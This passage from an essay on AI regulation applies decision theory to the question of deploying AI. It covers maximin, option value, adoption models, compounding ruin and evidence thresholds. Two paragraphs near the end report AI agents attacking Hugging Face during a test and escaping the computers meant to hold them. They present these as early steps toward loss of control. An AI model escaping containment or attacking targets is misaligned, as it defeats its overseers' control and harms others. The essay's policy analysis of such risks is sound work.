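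Extraordinary benefits pose a similar problem. Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, calls them wonders and treats them as the counterpart of catastrophes because they make people wealthier and healthier. Sunstein calls them miracles and writes that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He allows for maximax, Fuller's rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, when two options have similar downsides and one has an immensely better upside.

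A society that followed maximin could also exhaust its resources. Sunstein imagines one that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with ordinary dangers that are up to 90 per cent likely. After paying to eliminate even one catastrophe, it might have nothing left for the ordinary dangers. Wildavsky and Weiner had given a similar warning in *The Prophylactic Presidency*.

### Whether the probabilities are really unknown

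Some economists think officials can always assign probabilities to possible harms. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because people behave as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He asks how likely AI is to cause horrific harm in the next 50 years, offers 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent as possible answers, and sees no basis for choosing among them.

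But he concedes that complete uncertainty is rare. Officials can often put a probability within a range, and that may be enough for a decision. Suppose a government accepts only that the chance of human extinction from AI is between 1 and 20 per cent, and that a year's delay would remove a tenth of it. The delay would then lower the chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, the break-even reduction is 0.075 points, so the delay is worthwhile even at the bottom of the range. The government can reach this result without maximin, but it needs grounds for believing the lower limit of 1 per cent and the reduction of a tenth.

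The opposite mistake is to treat a risk that nobody can quantify as if it were zero. Farber (2012) reports in *Uncertainty* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements for nuclear facilities because it could not quantify the risk. Sunstein borrows a related warning from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who mocked the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the past. Someone with this habit might conclude that AI will cause no horrific harm because earlier inventions caused none.

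Sunstein says that decision theory cannot settle the hardest cases. But he thinks it is reasonable to take strong protective measures when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", and he gives AI as an example. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

That last remark is hard to reconcile with the rest of his work. He would hardly have accepted it from a supporter of the stricter arsenic limit, and too many precautions against AI could also lead to deaths. He does not settle when waiting to learn is imprudent, a question economists have studied since the 1970s.

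### The value of keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's classic 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considers whether to develop a natural area when people may later learn more about its value. A country can preserve the area now and develop it next year, but it cannot restore the area after developing it. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing the chance to use later information counts against developing, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Option value is the value of keeping that chance.

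Suppose that deploying an AI system would yield 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is dangerous and will cause a loss of 150 in the second period. The value of deploying now or waiting depends on what people can learn during the first period and whether they can still act on it.

| Course of action | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw | 10 + 10 − 10% of 150 | 5 |
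| Wait one period while research reveals the truth | 90% of 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period when only use reveals the truth | Nothing learned, so still not worth deploying | 0 |
| Deploy now, learn the truth and withdraw before any loss | 10 + 90% of 10 | 19 |

If research would soon reveal whether deployment is harmful, waiting is better than deploying irrevocably, because its expected value is 9 rather than 5. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10, but it avoids a 10 per cent chance of a net loss of 140 in the second, which is an expected loss of 14. Deployment would still pass an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, because its expected value is positive.

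At other probabilities of danger, irrevocable deployment has a positive value below about 13 per cent, but waiting for the research is better above about 7 per cent. Between those figures, a regulator who asked only whether the benefits of deployment exceeded the harms would approve it too early. Officials should therefore compare deploying now with both deploying later and never deploying.

If people can learn the truth only through use, waiting achieves nothing. In the second period, deployment would still offer a gain of 10 against an expected loss of 15, so nobody would deploy. Even the irrevocable deployment is then better than waiting, though people would learn of any danger too late to act on it.

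The ability to withdraw makes the biggest difference, even if it is imperfect. If withdrawal works with probability *w*, deploying now is worth 5 + 14*w*, which beats waiting for research when *w* is above about 29 per cent. But if the possible loss is 1,500 instead of 150, withdrawal has to work about 93 per cent of the time. A company that can switch off its own servers might meet that standard for many faults, but one that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them, so *w* is zero.

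Waiting can destroy options as well as preserve them, so a calculation of option value has to include both. A patient who dies while a treatment is on hold loses every later choice, and a pause may be hard to end once a country has built an agency to enforce it. In the example, waiting loses only the 10, which fairly describes a short delay to an office assistant but not a long delay to a cure.

Sunstein's use of options to justify precaution draws partly on Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, quotes Posner in its post *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*. He listed AI with particle accelerators and nanotechnology as a possible source of catastrophic accidents, and wrote that slowing down technology "may therefore be the right response".

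### Two models of AI adoption

Two recent economic models reach different conclusions about how fast to adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman divide the economy into sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a more productive new one. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, sectors that use it suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, regardless of how widely they use the technology.

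Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. Waiting provides information at no risk, and a sector that has not adopted the technology cannot be stuck with it if a disaster occurs. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. Taxing every sector at the same rate helps but is generally not enough, since the same technology can do far more damage in one sector than in another.

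Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, permanent damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2 per cent a year has a present value of about 33. If it grows by 4 per cent a year, the present value is 100. Faster progress thus triples the loss from permanent damage, while the gain from adopting a year earlier stays the same.

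In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans changes the assumption about learning. He finds generally a case for adopting AI faster if regulators discover harms only by watching people use it, because the harms then come to light sooner and people can respond to them. The case is stronger when adoption is reversible. In the example above, waiting is worth 9 under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption and 0 under Gans's, and the chance to reverse course raises the value of deploying from 5 to 19.

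Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses depends on a small dose being able to do only a small amount of harm. Suppose a developer irrevocably deploys the system to a tenth of its users, and their experience reveals the truth before the second period. If the possible loss also shrinks to a tenth, the trial is worth 8.6, nearly as much as waiting for free information. But if even the small trial could cause the entire loss of 150, it is worth −4.9, and not deploying at all is better.

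Both kinds of learning are realistic for AI, but for different harms. Nobody could find out in a laboratory how chatbots will change schools or the job market, so Gans's assumption fits those questions well, and much of the harm would be reversible. Developers can test whether a model helps people make weapons or break into computers before anyone else uses it, which is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. But they assume that learning is harmless, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in the middle of such a test. Slower adoption by hospitals and banks would not have prevented that attack. For the gravest dangers, the choice about when to take the risk may come when a developer trains or tests a model, before anyone adopts it.

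### Small chances of ruin that add up

The calculations so far treat a catastrophe as a very large loss to be averaged with the other outcomes. In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle and genetically modified organisms, Nassim Taleb and four co-authors objected that ruin, meaning a total and irreversible loss, needs its own rule. A gambler who loses everything cannot bet again, however good the odds, so he has no way to win his money back as he could after losing a tenth of it.

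A society that repeatedly accepts a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined. If each exposure has a chance *p* of causing ruin, independent of the others, the chance of at least one ruin in *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose each exposure carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin. The chance of ruin is about 10 per cent after 100 exposures, 63 per cent after 1,000 and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. An official who looked at any one exposure might reasonably find that its benefits justified the risk, but approving every similar case on the same grounds is dangerous.

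The result depends on *p* staying the same. If the annual chance of ruin starts at 1 in 1,000 but halves every decade, the total chance over all future time is only about 2 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest against accepting the same risk for ever, and weaker against accepting risk during a dangerous period that people have good reason to think will end. Supporters of rapid AI development could say that it is such a period, but they would have to explain why each new, more capable model should be safer than the last.

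Risk also compounds when a society refuses a new technology. If war and pandemics have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying civilisation each year, a society that permanently refuses a technology that could prevent them will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

A common objection to Taleb and his co-authors is that their rule would let tiny probabilities dictate every policy. If ruin is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs any finite benefit, and almost any decision could conceivably lead to ruin. A new vaccine might cause an unforeseen mutation, but banning it might allow a plague that kills everyone. Since both options have an infinite expected loss, the rule can't choose between them.

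The 2014 paper meets part of this objection by limiting its rule to systemic harm, the kind that can spread through a whole system and end in total ruin. Crossing the road may kill the person who does it but doesn't endanger humanity, so the rule permits it. The paper leaves small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management but applies the rule to genetically modified crops, because plants can spread and interact with ecosystems everywhere. This limit excludes most everyday decisions, but it doesn't rule out far-fetched stories about systemic ruin or help when both options might lead to it.

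Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially for about 30 years without an ecological catastrophe, and Sunstein says the case against them looks badly out of date. Taleb and his co-authors had already argued, in a passage Sunstein quotes, that the lack of observed harm "does not show absence of hidden risks". The arithmetic partly supports them. If the crops had a 10 per cent chance of causing ruin each year, the chance of getting through 30 years without it would be only 4 per cent, so a risk that high is very unlikely. But if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through would be 97 per cent, so the clean record does little to rule out a risk that small. Confidence that the crops will not cause ruin therefore has to come mainly from biology.

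### What evidence should make a catastrophe count

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He complains that even well-qualified commentators forget this when they discuss AI. Saying that an AI catastrophe is unlikely is not enough reason to ignore it, just as an airline could not ignore a fault because most flights would land safely.

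The rule becomes hard to use for the largest harms. Suppose a regulator ignores a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100 people, which is an expected loss of a tenth of a life. By the same standard, the regulator could ignore a danger to all 8 billion people only if it knew the probability was no higher than 1 in 80 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely, so the regulator would have to consider nearly every imaginable route to extinction.

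Gardiner tries to prevent this by requiring that a threat be realistic, but as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic is already judging its probability. That judgement can be rough, since a person can reasonably consider one threat too far-fetched to act on and another plausible enough, without being able to give a probability for either.

A more useful test is whether someone can describe how the disaster would happen in steps that others can examine, and whether observation or experiment supports some of those steps. The fear that modified bacteria would escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic passed this test in 1974. Each step was plausible, and researchers could then test the steps and relax the rules. An assertion that some technology might have unknown effects fails the test, because no evidence could count against it.

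The evidence partly supports fears about AI. Agents have escaped from the computers meant to hold them, attacked real targets and gone unnoticed for days. These are early steps in many accounts of how people might lose control of AI. Nobody has observed the later steps, in which a system pursues a harmful aim of its own, resists every attempt to stop it and becomes able to kill everyone. In the survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 or 10 per cent. That is not a reliable probability, but it makes the danger hard to dismiss as a fringe belief.

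The test should apply equally to disasters that critics expect precaution to cause, such as the authoritarian government that Thierer fears. If dangers on both sides pass the test, a government has to look for a measure that reduces one without greatly increasing the other, rather than just guarding against the more frightening one.

The amount of evidence required should also depend on the measure. A duty to report accidents imposes little burden and is easy to repeal, so a plausible mechanism with a few observed steps is enough to justify it. A short delay requires a reason to expect that developers will learn something during it. An indefinite worldwide ban could forgo enormous benefits and might be very hard to reverse, so its supporters need stronger evidence about the later steps of the mechanism, or a convincing argument that nobody could obtain that evidence in time.
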